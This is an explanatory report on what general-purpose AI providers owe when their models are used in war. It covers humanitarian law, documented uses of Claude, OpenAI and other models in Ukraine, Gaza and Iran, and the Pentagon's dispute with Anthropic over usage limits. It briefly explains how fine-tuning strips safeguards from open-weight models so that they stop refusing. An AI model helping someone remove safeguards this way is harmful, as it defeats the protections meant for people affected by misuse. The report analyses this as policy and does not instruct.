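# What providers of general-purpose AI owe when their models are used in armed conflict

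## The users, the providers and the law of war

General-purpose AI models run assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and can answer questions, write code and read documents on almost any subject. Soldiers, aid workers and civilians in war zones use them much as people elsewhere do, and some armed forces now buy them. International humanitarian law (IHL), which limits how the sides in a war may fight and protects people who are not fighting, developed long before these models existed. A provider is the company that develops a model and hosts or releases it. Governments, lawyers and the providers themselves disagree about what a provider owes, and to whom, when its model is used in a war.

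A small drone flies well empty but wobbles with a kilogram under its frame, so its owner asks a model how to tune the flight controller. This circuit board reads the drone's motion sensors many times a second and adjusts the speed of each motor to keep the drone steady. Tuning sets how strongly the board corrects, and a heavier load usually needs different settings. The request is ordinary, and in Ukraine four different people could plausibly send it on the same afternoon.

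The first user is a soldier, whose one-kilogram payload is an explosive. Ukraine's general staff attributes more than half of the destruction on the front line to first-person-view drones, which pilots steer through goggles, according to *Ukraine's DIY drone makers are helping fighters on the front lines* (Beardsley, 2025), a report for the American broadcaster NPR.

Another sender builds such drones at home and tests them with a dummy weight. Beardsley visited a basement in Kyiv where volunteers make about 100 attack drones a month. They work under Andrii Yukhno, a former barista who learned to build drones from online classes and knew of at least 15 similar workshops in the city. An earlier NPR story (Michigan Public, 2024) described a software developer named Anton who assembled drones at his kitchen table after work.

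Another user is a farmer who wants to hang a camera under the drone and look for mines before ploughing. Ukraine's economy ministry estimates that explosives may contaminate more than 139,300 square kilometres of land and that clearing it will take over a decade and cost $35 billion (Bandouil, 2025, *AI-powered drone company to assist in demining Ukrainian farmlands*). The farm company Nibulon has hired a specialist firm to survey its fields from the air. The Star's *Man, machine and AI combine in battle to clear Ukraine of mines* (2026) describes other deminers who already steer an unmanned digger by joystick from inside a steel cage.

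The last sender, an aid volunteer with a box of antibiotics, also has real counterparts. Flying's *Draganfly Medical Response Drone Arrives In Ukraine* covers an aid group that trained operators for a drone able to carry 35 pounds of medical supplies. United24 Media's *New Drone Service to Deliver Life-Saving Medications in Ukraine's Ivano-Frankivsk Region* describes a project to fly medicine to residents of one rural community starting in April 2025.

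The model receives nearly the same words each time. Even the name of the software on the board tells a provider little about the user. The Linux Foundation's *Drone & Flight Controller Firmware* lists free programs that serve racing pilots, researchers and industry. ArduPilot, a free autopilot that a hobbyist started in his basement, guided the drones in Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian long-range bombers, according to 404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software*. People also change roles. Yukhno began the war delivering food and medicine around Kyiv, so a provider that had classified him as an aid volunteer would soon have been wrong.

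### Hosted and open-weight models

A provider's options for handling any of these requests depend first on where the model runs. A model consists largely of its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it turns an input into an output. A hosted model's weights stay on servers that the provider or its cloud partner controls. The farmer's question travels over a network to one of these servers, which runs the model and sends back the reply.

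That arrangement lets the provider intervene in several ways. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists customer identity checks, input and output filters, monitoring for misuse, and enforcement of the usage policy, the provider's published rules for users. A provider can also close an account or change the model for all users. OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an April 2025 update had made the model excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm.

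Providers of closed models control the servers their models run on, but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, concede that even these providers have only a narrow view of what happens downstream. If a user asks how to fix a drone that wobbles, for example, the provider can read the request but cannot see what the drone is carrying.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The farmer copies the files once and runs them on a laptop with no internet connection, so the provider never receives the question. Tse and colleagues count this among the benefits of openness because local use suits places where the internet is poor or data must not leave the premises. Both conditions are common near a front line.

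In exchange, the provider gives up much of its control over the model. Anyone who has the files can turn off the filters that came with them and train the model further on a modest set of examples until it stops refusing requests. Casper and colleagues report that people have altered thousands of text models in this way. The provider also cannot take the files back, a point the *International AI Safety Report 2026* stresses. OpenAI could reverse its GPT-4o update, but it cannot recall gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that users were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Tse and colleagues call release "one-directional" because a company can open a closed model later but cannot undo the release.

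The provider of an open-weight model makes its important choices before release. It decides what the model learns from, how hard to make tampering, whether to try the model on a limited group first, what licence to attach, and whether to publish at all. A determined user can undo any safeguard with enough further training, and according to Casper and colleagues, a developer can at most hope to make that work burdensome. The largest open-weight models also need expensive hardware and skilled staff, which puts them within reach of a defence ministry but not of someone working at home, although a person asking why a drone wobbles hardly needs the largest model.

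*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) draws the line at download, after which copies can be moved and changed out of the developer's sight. This is roughly right for war, but it leaves out the integrator, which often stands between provider and soldier. An integrator builds a provider's model into its own product and sells that product to the user. According to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), US forces reportedly relied on Maven Smart System, a Palantir military data platform with Anthropic's Claude built in, during the American-led air campaign against Iran that began in February 2026.

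An integrator typically decides what data the model receives, what instructions accompany each question and how the answer appears on an officer's screen. The provider may deal only with the integrator and rely on it for any knowledge of the users. The provider can still write conditions into its contract with the integrator, and it can withdraw a hosted model. If the integrator has built on an open-weight model, the provider may not know that the product exists.

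### What the law of war requires

IHL applies only in armed conflict, and it applies equally to both sides, whoever started the war. Its duties fall mainly on the parties to the conflict, meaning the states or organised armed groups that are fighting. For wars between states, the main rules on attacks are in *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that Ukraine and Russia have joined and the United States has not. Many of its rules also bind states outside the treaty as customary law, which develops from practices that states follow and accept as legally binding. Henckaerts's *List of Customary Rules of International Humanitarian Law* sets out the rules that a study for the International Committee of the Red Cross found to be customary. Most of the listed rules on attacks also apply in civil wars.

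The Protocol classifies people by whether they belong to the armed forces, which consist of all organised forces, groups and units under a command that answers to a party to the conflict. Members of the armed forces, apart from medical staff and chaplains, are combatants. They have the right to fight, and the enemy may attack them. Everyone outside the armed forces is a civilian, and an attacker who is unsure whether someone is a civilian must treat them as one. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they participate directly in hostilities, and lawyers apply a narrow test for direct participation.

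Of the four people with the wobbling drone, the soldier is a combatant and the others are civilians. The law gives some civilians extra protection. Parties must respect and protect humanitarian relief personnel and their equipment, which helps the aid volunteer if they work within a relief operation. The Protocol counts detecting and marking dangerous areas as civil defence, and gives special protection to civilians who answer the authorities' appeal for help and do this work under their direction. A farmer who surveys a field on his own initiative has only the protection that every civilian has.

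Three principles govern attacks. A workshop like Yukhno's can illustrate all three, because Beardsley could hear children at a nearby kindergarten through its windows. Suppose that Russian forces discover such a workshop.

Under the principle of distinction, parties to an armed conflict may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A basement that produces a hundred attack drones a month very probably meets that definition, while a kindergarten in ordinary use does not.

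Proportionality limits attacks even on lawful targets. Attackers may not launch an attack if they should expect it to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The Protocol gives no formula for this comparison. It depends on what a commander could expect beforehand, so the outcome alone neither proves a breach nor excuses a reckless decision.

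The principle of precaution governs how attacks are planned and carried out. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target and choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm as low as they can. They must warn civilians the attack may affect, unless circumstances do not permit it, and must call the attack off if the target turns out to be civilian or the expected harm to civilians excessive. Defenders such as Ukraine must also keep military objectives out of densely populated areas as far as feasible.

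All of these judgements are made about a particular attack. Advice on a flight controller comes days or weeks earlier, when there is no target to verify and no bystanders to count. A model inside a targeting platform is used much closer to the decision, and Human Rights Watch argues that unreliable output can leave officers unable to apply the law properly, because they cannot see where the output is wrong. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes and helps to develop IHL, holds that the law covers AI like any other means of warfare and that the humans who use it remain legally responsible.

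No treaty on the law of war mentions AI providers. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions places duties on the states that have joined it, the parties to a conflict, and the people who plan attacks. Even its rule requiring a legal review of new weapons before use applies to the state that develops or acquires the weapon, not to the manufacturer.

IHL binds individuals as well as the parties to a conflict. The ICRC's *What private businesses need to know about international humanitarian law* (2024) explains that it applies to anyone whose activities are sufficiently connected to an armed conflict, including company staff. Businesses and their employees risk criminal or civil liability, mostly in national courts, for committing violations or being complicit in them. States must ensure that companies under their authority respect the law.

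Providers also face risks themselves. Rodenhäuser, D'Cunha and colleagues note in *From hackers to tech companies* (2025) that armed forces in current wars rely on technology firms for computing power, networks and security. The ICRC regards these firms and their employees as civilian by default, but a data centre can become a military objective, like the basement in Kyiv, if a party to the conflict uses it to make an effective contribution to military action.

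### Three senses of obligation

People who argue about what providers owe use "obligation" to mean three different things, and much of the argument comes from mixing them up.

Binding law is the narrowest source of obligation. A rule of international humanitarian law or a national statute applies whether or not the company agreed to it, and a court or regulator can penalize a breach.

A contract or a published promise binds a company because the company made it. A contract with a defence ministry may allow uses that the company's public usage policy forbids, and either side can insist on its terms. A promise on a website is weaker because the company can usually rewrite it and the people it was meant to protect can rarely sue.

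A moral duty is something a company ought to do even if no law or promise requires it. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights mainly set out duties of this kind. They are not a treaty, and they gain legal force only where a statute or contract adopts them. Human Rights Watch relies on them when it says that technology companies must avoid contributing to abuses and take extra care in conflict zones.

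The volunteer maker's case shows how far the three can diverge. Suppose he writes that the drone will carry explosives, and a hosted model helps him anyway. IHL has no general rule against helping to arm a party to a conflict, though knowingly helping with a war crime is another matter, and national export or sanctions law may apply. If the usage policy bars work on weapons, the user has broken his terms and the provider has failed to enforce its own policy. Whether the provider did wrong is a separate question that may depend on who is defending whom, what the drone hits, and what the consequences of refusing would have been.

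There are four main views of what providers owe, and they differ largely in which kind of obligation they treat as decisive. The first is that the law, not the provider, should set the limits, so a provider that sells to a lawful government should let it use the model for anything the law allows. The second is that providers should set limits of their own and refuse some uses to every customer, including lawful governments. The third is that developers who release open-weight models should leave everyone free to use them for any purpose, including war. The fourth is that providers owe care, under humanitarian and human rights standards, to the people their products may harm, and must look for that harm and reduce it whatever the customer's contract permits.

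## Documented uses of commercial models in recent wars

All four views depend on beliefs about what models do in war, and the public record on that is patchy. Armed forces classify their operations, and the people who know most risk their careers by talking to reporters. The evidence about a single case can also be strong on one point and weak on another. For example, there is little doubt that US forces had Claude on their classified networks during the war with Iran, but far less is public about what it contributed to any particular strike.

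The evidence comes in four grades. Official statements are public statements that governments, armed forces or companies make on their own behalf, and they may be both authoritative and self-serving. Court and contract records show that someone sued, paid or agreed to supply something, so they usually prove access to a model but not how anyone used it. Named reporting rests on documents that journalists or researchers have examined, or on people they identify. Reports from anonymous sources may be just as accurate, but outsiders cannot judge how much the sources knew.

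### Language models and vision software

Press accounts of AI in war often treat purpose-built vision software and general-purpose models as the same thing. Engineers train the vision software on labelled pictures to pick out a few kinds of object, such as tanks or artillery, in new footage. Unlike that software, the general-purpose models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are best known for selling can read an intercepted message or answer a question. An obligation on these providers cannot cover drone software they had no part in.

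Most of the AI aboard drones in Ukraine is vision software. Ukrainian companies train small models on small sets of images so that the models fit on cheap chips, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. CSIS interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. It reports that 10 to 20 per cent of drones reach their target under manual control, compared with 70 to 80 per cent with autonomous navigation. This improvement, which does not involve chatbots, is probably the largest measured effect of AI on the fighting in Ukraine.

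A company's name doesn't reliably show which kind of software is involved. Palantir, whose Maven platform includes Claude, also helped create Brave1 Dataroom, a secure store of Ukrainian battlefield data. The Insider's *General AI* reports that more than 100 companies use the store to train over 80 models that detect and intercept aerial targets. Those are vision models, but readers of an article about Palantir's "AI in Ukraine" could easily think a language model is guiding interceptors.

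### Ukraine

The earliest well-known case dates from 2023, when The Economist reported that some Ukrainian groups making bombs for drones had taken "engineering tips" from ChatGPT. Tom's Hardware also covered the story in *Ukraine Uses ChatGPT and 3D Printing for Drone Bombs*. One soldier estimated that about 200 groups were then making explosives of their own design, many with 3D printers. A man in Kyiv nicknamed Lyosha had developed an 800-gram bomb with his friends. The army wanted 1,500 a day, but the group could make only 1,000.

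Tom's Hardware acknowledges that The Economist did not attribute any specific improvement in a bomb to ChatGPT. The users were anonymous, and their questions could have been about anything from plastic casings to printer settings. The story is plausible evidence that volunteer makers turned to a commercial chatbot, but it does not show that the chatbot made their bombs deadlier. It also concerns a model and safeguards that OpenAI has since replaced several times.

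Better evidence from 2025 and 2026 concerns commercial data platforms. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister until the summer of 2026, has said in an official statement that Ukraine uses Palantir systems to analyse and plan long-range strikes inside Russia, one of the most consequential tasks in the war. He has not confirmed which Palantir product the armed forces use. The company's platforms bring together satellite images, drone footage and other intelligence, which does not in itself require a language model.

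Palantir sells a language-model layer, the Artificial Intelligence Platform. An operator types a question, and the software proposes several courses of action and forecasts how each might turn out. The Insider calls the platform a key part of what Palantir offers. But a customer can use Palantir's maps and data links without it, so Fedorov's statement does not show that a language model was used to plan a strike.

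The same caution applies to PRISMA, a platform that Ukraine's military intelligence agency uses for long-range drone operations. Its name became public in May 2026, when it appeared on screens in the background of a CNN report. PRISMA uses data from earlier missions, such as where Russian forces intercepted drones and what their radars covered, to work out thousands of new routes at a time. A pro-war Russian Telegram channel has suggested that PRISMA runs on top of Gotham, Palantir's platform for armed forces and intelligence agencies. The channel is not a neutral source, and conventional optimisation software has long been used to find routes around radar.

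Another Ukrainian tool, Griselda, extracts intelligence from group chats and intercepted Russian communications. CSIS estimates that AI replaces 99 per cent of the human labour in this kind of text and sound analysis. Language models are well suited to such work, but text-analysis tools existed long before ChatGPT, so the task alone does not show whether Griselda uses a language model.

Palantir also supplies civilian ministries in Ukraine. The economy ministry uses Foundry, the company's platform for civilian customers, to help decide which land to clear of mines first, and the education ministry uses it to assess the safety of schools. A rule that barred Palantir or its model suppliers from Ukraine would therefore affect farmers and schools as well as the military.

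### Russia

Russian forces have less access to hosted American models, so the main question about them concerns open-weight models, which can be downloaded. Russian developers adapt Meta's Llama, the French company Mistral's models and Alibaba's Qwen for military use and run them on their own servers, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* adds the Chinese model DeepSeek to the list. Chinese military researchers have also built on Llama.

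CSIS followed more than 150 Russian Telegram channels, including closed groups for engineers and volunteer developers, and read military journals and official documents. This clear method makes its claim that Russians are adapting foreign models credible. Its evidence of what the adapted models do at the front is weaker. CSIS states the adaptation as a fact in its summary, but its longer discussion of language models is largely a forecast, based partly on the skills that Russian employers ask for in job advertisements.

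Russian military specialists rate their own language software poorly. On a nine-point scale of technological readiness, which runs from early research to systems that work in the field, they place software for text at levels 1 to 3 and software for images and sound at levels 6 to 9. CSIS found no certified military language system in operational use. There is demand for such software, since Russian commanders spend more than 55 per cent of their time on an operation drafting, presenting and approving documents.

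Russian soldiers may use language models even without certified software. Units coordinated attacks over Discord, a chat service for gamers, and many continued after the Russian authorities banned it in 2024. Others marked targets in a hiking app. An officer could similarly run a small open-weight model on a laptop to summarise a report, and outsiders would be unlikely to find out.

The documented AI in Russian weapons is again mostly vision software. Ukrainian engineers who examined captured V2U attack drones found an onboard computer, which interprets camera images, but none of the radio parts that a pilot would need. CSIS concludes that the V2U is probably fully autonomous, meaning that it can fly, choose a target and strike without an operator. Even careful accounts can blur the difference between vision software and general-purpose models. CSIS lists YOLO beside Llama and Mistral among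 the models that Russians adapt, but YOLO is a family of vision models that find objects in pictures. The claim that Russia puts open models into weapons may well be true of YOLO but unproved for Llama.

*How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine*, from the Ukrainian outlet Frontliner, traces Russia's use of AI from a faked video of President Zelenskyy in 2022 to autonomous drones in 2026 as if these were stages of one technology. Its examples of generated text come from propaganda, including a network of false news sites that imitated Bild and The Guardian. State hackers also use commercial chatbots, but neither use is evidence of a language model in a Russian weapon.

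### Israel and Gaza

The best-documented use of commercial language models in a war is Israel's. *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), an Associated Press report based on internal company data and documents, states that the Israeli military's use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI in March 2024 was nearly 200 times what it had been before the week leading up to the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. By July 2024 the military was storing more than 13.6 petabytes on Microsoft's servers, twice as much as before.

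A 200-fold increase is hard to interpret without the starting level, because use that starts near zero can multiply quickly. The figure measures computing, not the number of people the military tracked or attacked. The data shows heavy use of transcription and translation tools and of OpenAI models, but not which OpenAI models were used.

An unnamed Israeli intelligence officer told reporters that the military uses Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, to transcribe and translate phone calls, texts and audio messages collected through mass surveillance. The officer then searches the text, for instance for conversations between two particular people or for passages in which people give each other directions. Analysts can check the results against the military's own targeting systems, which help to pinpoint locations. By this account, the military uses commercial models to prepare material for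 targeting and Israeli software for the later steps.

Translation mistakes can still reach the target list. Another intelligence officer had seen targeting errors based on incorrect machine translations from Arabic into Hebrew. OpenAI acknowledges that Whisper, its transcription and translation model, can invent words that nobody spoke, but the officer did not identify the software behind the errors. The Israeli military says that an Arabic speaker is supposed to check translations, and that analysts examine possible targets independently, together with senior officers.

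OpenAI told the AP that it had no partnership with Israel's military. That can be consistent with the AP's findings, because the military bought OpenAI's models from Microsoft, through its Azure cloud service. OpenAI could therefore say that the military was not its customer.

Microsoft's statements grew more specific during 2025. In May the company acknowledged its part in the war but said it had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used Azure or its AI to target or harm people in Gaza, Fortune reported. In August The Guardian alleged that an Israeli unit was storing recordings from broad surveillance of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft (2025) opened a formal review and said that its standard terms forbid such use. In September the company's president told employees that Microsoft had disabled some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry (Smith, 2025, *Update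 on ongoing Microsoft review*).

The unit was Unit 8200, which intercepts communications. According to CTech, an Israeli business publication, Smith wrote that the review had found evidence for parts of The Guardian's account, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. The reviewers examined contracts, accounts and internal messages, but not the unit's data. Still, a seller rarely admits such a thing about a customer without good reason, so the admission is stronger evidence than most official statements. It supports the claim that AI services formed part of a surveillance operation, but does not establish that a model selected anyone for attack.

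The evidence of military use is less certain for Google. Google and Amazon supply cloud and AI services to Israel under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract from 2021. A former Google employee alleged in a confidential complaint to US regulators that the company broke its own rules in 2024 by helping an Israeli military contractor analyse drone footage, according to The Washington Post's *Google helped Israeli military contractor with AI, whistleblower alleges* (2026).

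*Google helped Israeli military contractor with AI, whistleblower alleges* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2026) describes a complaint about a request sent to Google's customer support in July 2024 from an Israel Defense Forces email address. The sender wanted Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, to be more reliable at spotting objects such as drones and armoured vehicles in footage. The name on the request matched that of a listed employee of CloudEx, which the complainant described as a military contractor. Google rejects the allegation, and nobody has shown publicly that the footage came from Gaza. If the account is right, a general-purpose model was doing a job normally done by purpose-built vision software. Models that accept images make the boundary between the two less clear than it was in 2023.

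Shoker and Dorsey's *Testing the Limits* cites reports that, during the war in Gaza, some soldiers had only 20 seconds to validate a target from a list of 37,000. The list came from a system that Israel's military built itself, not from an American language model.

### Venezuela and Iran

US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, and reports soon followed that they had used Claude. Oninvest's *Anthropic's AI played a key role in U.S. strikes on Iran* relays The Washington Post's account, in which unnamed sources linked the Claude-equipped Maven platform to the operation. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* refers only to an unspecified Palantir system. Whether Claude summarised intelligence, compared plans or drafted paperwork is not public. The evidence comes from anonymous sources and supports little beyond the claim that Claude was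 used.

The record on Iran is much fuller. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks, and the Pentagon signed an expanded agreement with Anthropic in July 2025. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, later said that his department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" for AI on those networks. The contracts and his remark make it close to certain that Claude was the language model in Maven when the United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026. The Washington Post's sources said that most US military units had come to use Claude with Maven daily.

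Much of the argument since then has been about the figure of 1,000 targets. US forces struck about that many in the first 24 hours of the campaign in Iran, according to the Post report that appears in The News' *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). Shoker and Dorsey write that the United States credits AI systems with generating roughly 1,000 targets a day. They also report that more than 13,000 targets were struck in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. The figure of 1,000 therefore describes strikes on the opening day, when planners could use lists they had prepared in advance, rather than the pace of the whole war. Generating a target is also different from striking it, and the matching numbers make the two easy to confuse.

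It is harder to say how much of this work a language model did. In Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, an anonymous official from the US agency that handles satellite imagery credits computer vision with making targeting ten times faster and language models with a further fivefold gain. CSIS repeats these figures and separately calls the first day's strikes a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Together the two software gains would make targeting fifty times faster, but strikes evidently did not rise in proportion, because aircraft, missiles and crews also limit how much an air force can hit. The fivefold figure is one unnamed official's estimate of speed and does not measure a language model's share of the bombing.

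Earlier exercises suggest that much of the gain came before Claude. In 2023 and 2024, before Claude reached classified networks through Palantir, a US Army corps used Maven to match the targeting performance of a celebrated cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps needed about 20 people, while the older cell had used more than 2,000. Much of the improvement must have come from combining scattered data in one map and from software that labels objects in images.

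The American defence publication Defense One makes a similar case about Iran in *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026). It argues that Claude appears to be an add-on to Maven, because most of the platform's functions predate large language models. Relying on the journalist Shashank Joshi, it describes Claude as a sophisticated interface that helps coordinate the other software but does not itself recommend targets. Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Dorsey, a scholar of international law, disagree and write that US forces in Iran used language models to identify and prioritise targets.

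Press summaries tend to describe Maven as a whole, so they do not establish what Claude did within it. According to The Decoder, the Post reported that "the system" had suggested hundreds of targets, ranked them and supplied their coordinates. The Guardian added that Palantir's software recommends weapons and assesses the legal grounds for a strike. Both reports could be true even if Claude did none of these things.

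Sean Batir, who was chief technology officer for Maven at the satellite-imagery agency until 2025, gave the most concrete account of the language model's role. He told Manson that language models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action. They can also look for patterns over time in thousands of detections from the vision software. Palantir's documentation, which CSIS reviewed, describes tools for asking questions about uploaded documents and building specialised assistants, and a library that helps staff decide what intelligence they may share with allies.

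Batir spoke on the record from direct experience, but he was describing capabilities, not the war in Iran. If analysts use the models as he describes, "interface" understates the models' role. Software that points an analyst to a pattern among thousands of detections influences where the analyst looks next, even if a person selects every target, as Pentagon policy requires. Defense One is probably right that Claude was not the engine of the campaign, but the available evidence does not justify putting a percentage on its contribution.

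Official statements are mostly about speed. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, has said that AI lets his planners do in seconds what used to take hours or days. The Pentagon also reports using AI to help protect civilians. During an Army exercise, a layer of civilian data for Maven and an assistant called AskSage reportedly cut the time needed to validate information about civilian surroundings by 97 per cent. Shoker and Dorsey point out that nobody has independently verified this and that faster validation is not necessarily better.

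In the campaign's worst known error, a Tomahawk missile killed 175 people at a girls' school in Minab, immediately raising questions about Claude's role. The Pentagon's preliminary investigation found that the building had once belonged to the military base next door. It was fenced off between 2013 and 2016, and the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change. An outdated record can mislead people whether or not they use a language model. Defense One infers that Maven let targeting move faster than staff could check the data, which is a reasonable criticism of the whole process but not evidence that Claude made the mistake.

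### The Chinese ship

One American intelligence error has been traced to a chatbot. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a report circulated across the US military that wrongly warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Forces began planning to act, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026).

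An analyst used an AI chatbot that misidentified the cargo of a Chinese ship. American forces were preparing to intercept the ship when officials discovered the mistake and called off the operation, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), which carried AFP's summary of a CNN story. One source said that the intelligence report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war."

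CNN relied on four anonymous sources familiar with the incident, and AFP repeated its findings without confirming them separately. US Central Command did not immediately respond to AFP's request for comment. Four sources are much better than one, but the case still lacks confirmation from a document or an official. AFP's summary does not identify the chatbot, so the error cannot be attributed to any particular provider.

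Even so, the story is important because the task looks harmless. The analyst asked what a ship was carrying, as a customs officer or an insurer might ask the same model. A provider that watched only for requests about weapons and killing could have missed this request, which came closer to causing an armed clash between two nuclear powers than any documented request for engineering advice.

### Evidence by task

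Across these wars, the evidence is strongest for the use of commercial models in translation and weakest for their use in weapon engineering. Their use in producing target lists gets the most attention, but most of the good evidence on this is about platforms such as Maven rather than the language models inside them.

| Task | Main cases | Strength of evidence | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
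| Translation and transcription | Israeli forces, using Microsoft and OpenAI models through Azure | Strong. Mednick and colleagues examined internal data, and Microsoft confirmed that the defence ministry used its AI services. Anonymous officers described the work. | Which model made which errors, and whether any led to a strike |
| Analysis of intelligence | The Chinese ship; Claude within Maven | Moderate. Four anonymous sources describe the ship error, and a named former official explains what language models can do in Maven. | Which chatbot misidentified the cargo, and how often analysts rely on such answers |
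| Planning | Ukrainian long-range strikes with Palantir software; the capture of Maduro | Mixed. Ukraine's use of Palantir rests on an official statement, and Claude's role in Venezuela on anonymous sources. | Whether a language model shaped either plan |
| Target lists | Maven in Iran | Strong for the platform, from official statements and contracts. Weak for the language model, whose role Defense One and Shoker and Dorsey dispute. | What share of the targets, if any, came from Claude |
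| Weapon engineering | Ukrainian bomb-makers using ChatGPT in 2023 | Weak. It rests on one press report about anonymous users. | Whether the advice improved any weapon |

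## The view that the law, and not the supplier, should set the limits

People who hold the first of the four views think the government should decide whether an army may use a commercial model to plan a strike or search intercepted phone calls. They accept that a company may decline to sell to an armed force, but they think a company that does sell should not add limits of its own.

### The argument from democratic authority

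In a democracy, voters choose the people who command the armed forces. Legislators fund and can investigate those forces, and courts can try soldiers who commit crimes. The public did not elect Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and cannot vote him out. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, wrote in a February 2026 post that the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives", would decide the future of the armed forces. The post appears in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the fullest public record of his dispute with Anthropic.

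International humanitarian law also supports this view, since its rules on attacks bind the attacker and not the attacker's suppliers. A commander deciding whether a strike is proportionate usually knows far more about the target and the people nearby than the company that supplied the model, and may stand trial if the judgement is reckless. Holders of this view think whoever carries the legal responsibility should make the decision.

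Supporters of this view also argue that a commander who builds an operation around a model needs it to keep working until the operation ends. The provider might withdraw it, the model might refuse a task, or the contract might require permission that comes too late. Pentagon undersecretary Emil Michael stated in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders described such a permission arrangement in December 2025. By his account, the Pentagon would have had to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its red lines, the uses it will not support for any customer.

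Elon Musk said in 2023 that he had refused an emergency request to extend Starlink, his satellite internet service, to Sevastopol for a Ukrainian attack on the Russian fleet. Starlink is not an AI model, but the episode shows that one executive can affect an operation in a war his country is not fighting.

A military that buys from several providers could face several lists of forbidden uses, and each provider could add to its list. Sharon Swingle, the government's lawyer, told an appeals court that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines" from Anthropic, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The government has also argued that guardrails it does not know about could endanger civilians as well as troops, Lawfare reported. For example, a model that refuses to answer a question about a building's occupants could leave an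 officer knowing less about who is inside.

Anthropic accepts part of this argument. In a statement on 26 February 2026, Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He denied that his company had ever objected to a particular operation. He and Hegseth disagreed about whether a supplier may put a few general limits in a contract before any operation begins.

Some opponents of military AI also think companies should not make these decisions. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, objects to companies making decisions that states are obliged to make. A state cannot meet its duties to review new weapons and verify targets by citing a supplier's usage policy. On this view, a company's red lines can do harm, because they give the impression that someone has checked every use they don't prohibit.

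Khlaaf's objection and Hegseth's lead to different policies. If legislatures and treaties set the limits, those limits may be strict, as critics of military AI generally want. Hegseth wants suppliers to add no limits beyond current law. A person can therefore believe that the law should set the limits and still think that current law allows far too much.

### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

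The Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers, since March 2025, under a usage policy with fewer restrictions than the commercial one. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and its relations with the department were good. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Pentagon officials did not consider the remaining restrictions a security risk at the time.

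That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and make the model available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, which barred using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans.

Hegseth made the demand general policy in a memorandum on AI strategy on 9 January 2026. Under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism", he ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into every contract through which the department buys AI services. The memorandum also calls for models "free from usage policy constraints", according to *When the Court Said Orwellian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The directive named no company, so it applied to Anthropic's competitors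 too.

A second quarrel grew out of the capture of Venezuela's president on 3 January. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports in the court record identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the one in Venezuela, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael wrote that the episode made him doubt whether the software would keep working. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the use. The public record does not show whether the executive was worried about law, ethics or the model's reliability.

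Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government shut a company out of defence contracts. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. This second threat is hard to reconcile with the first, because it would treat a company he was prepared to label a risk as essential to national security.

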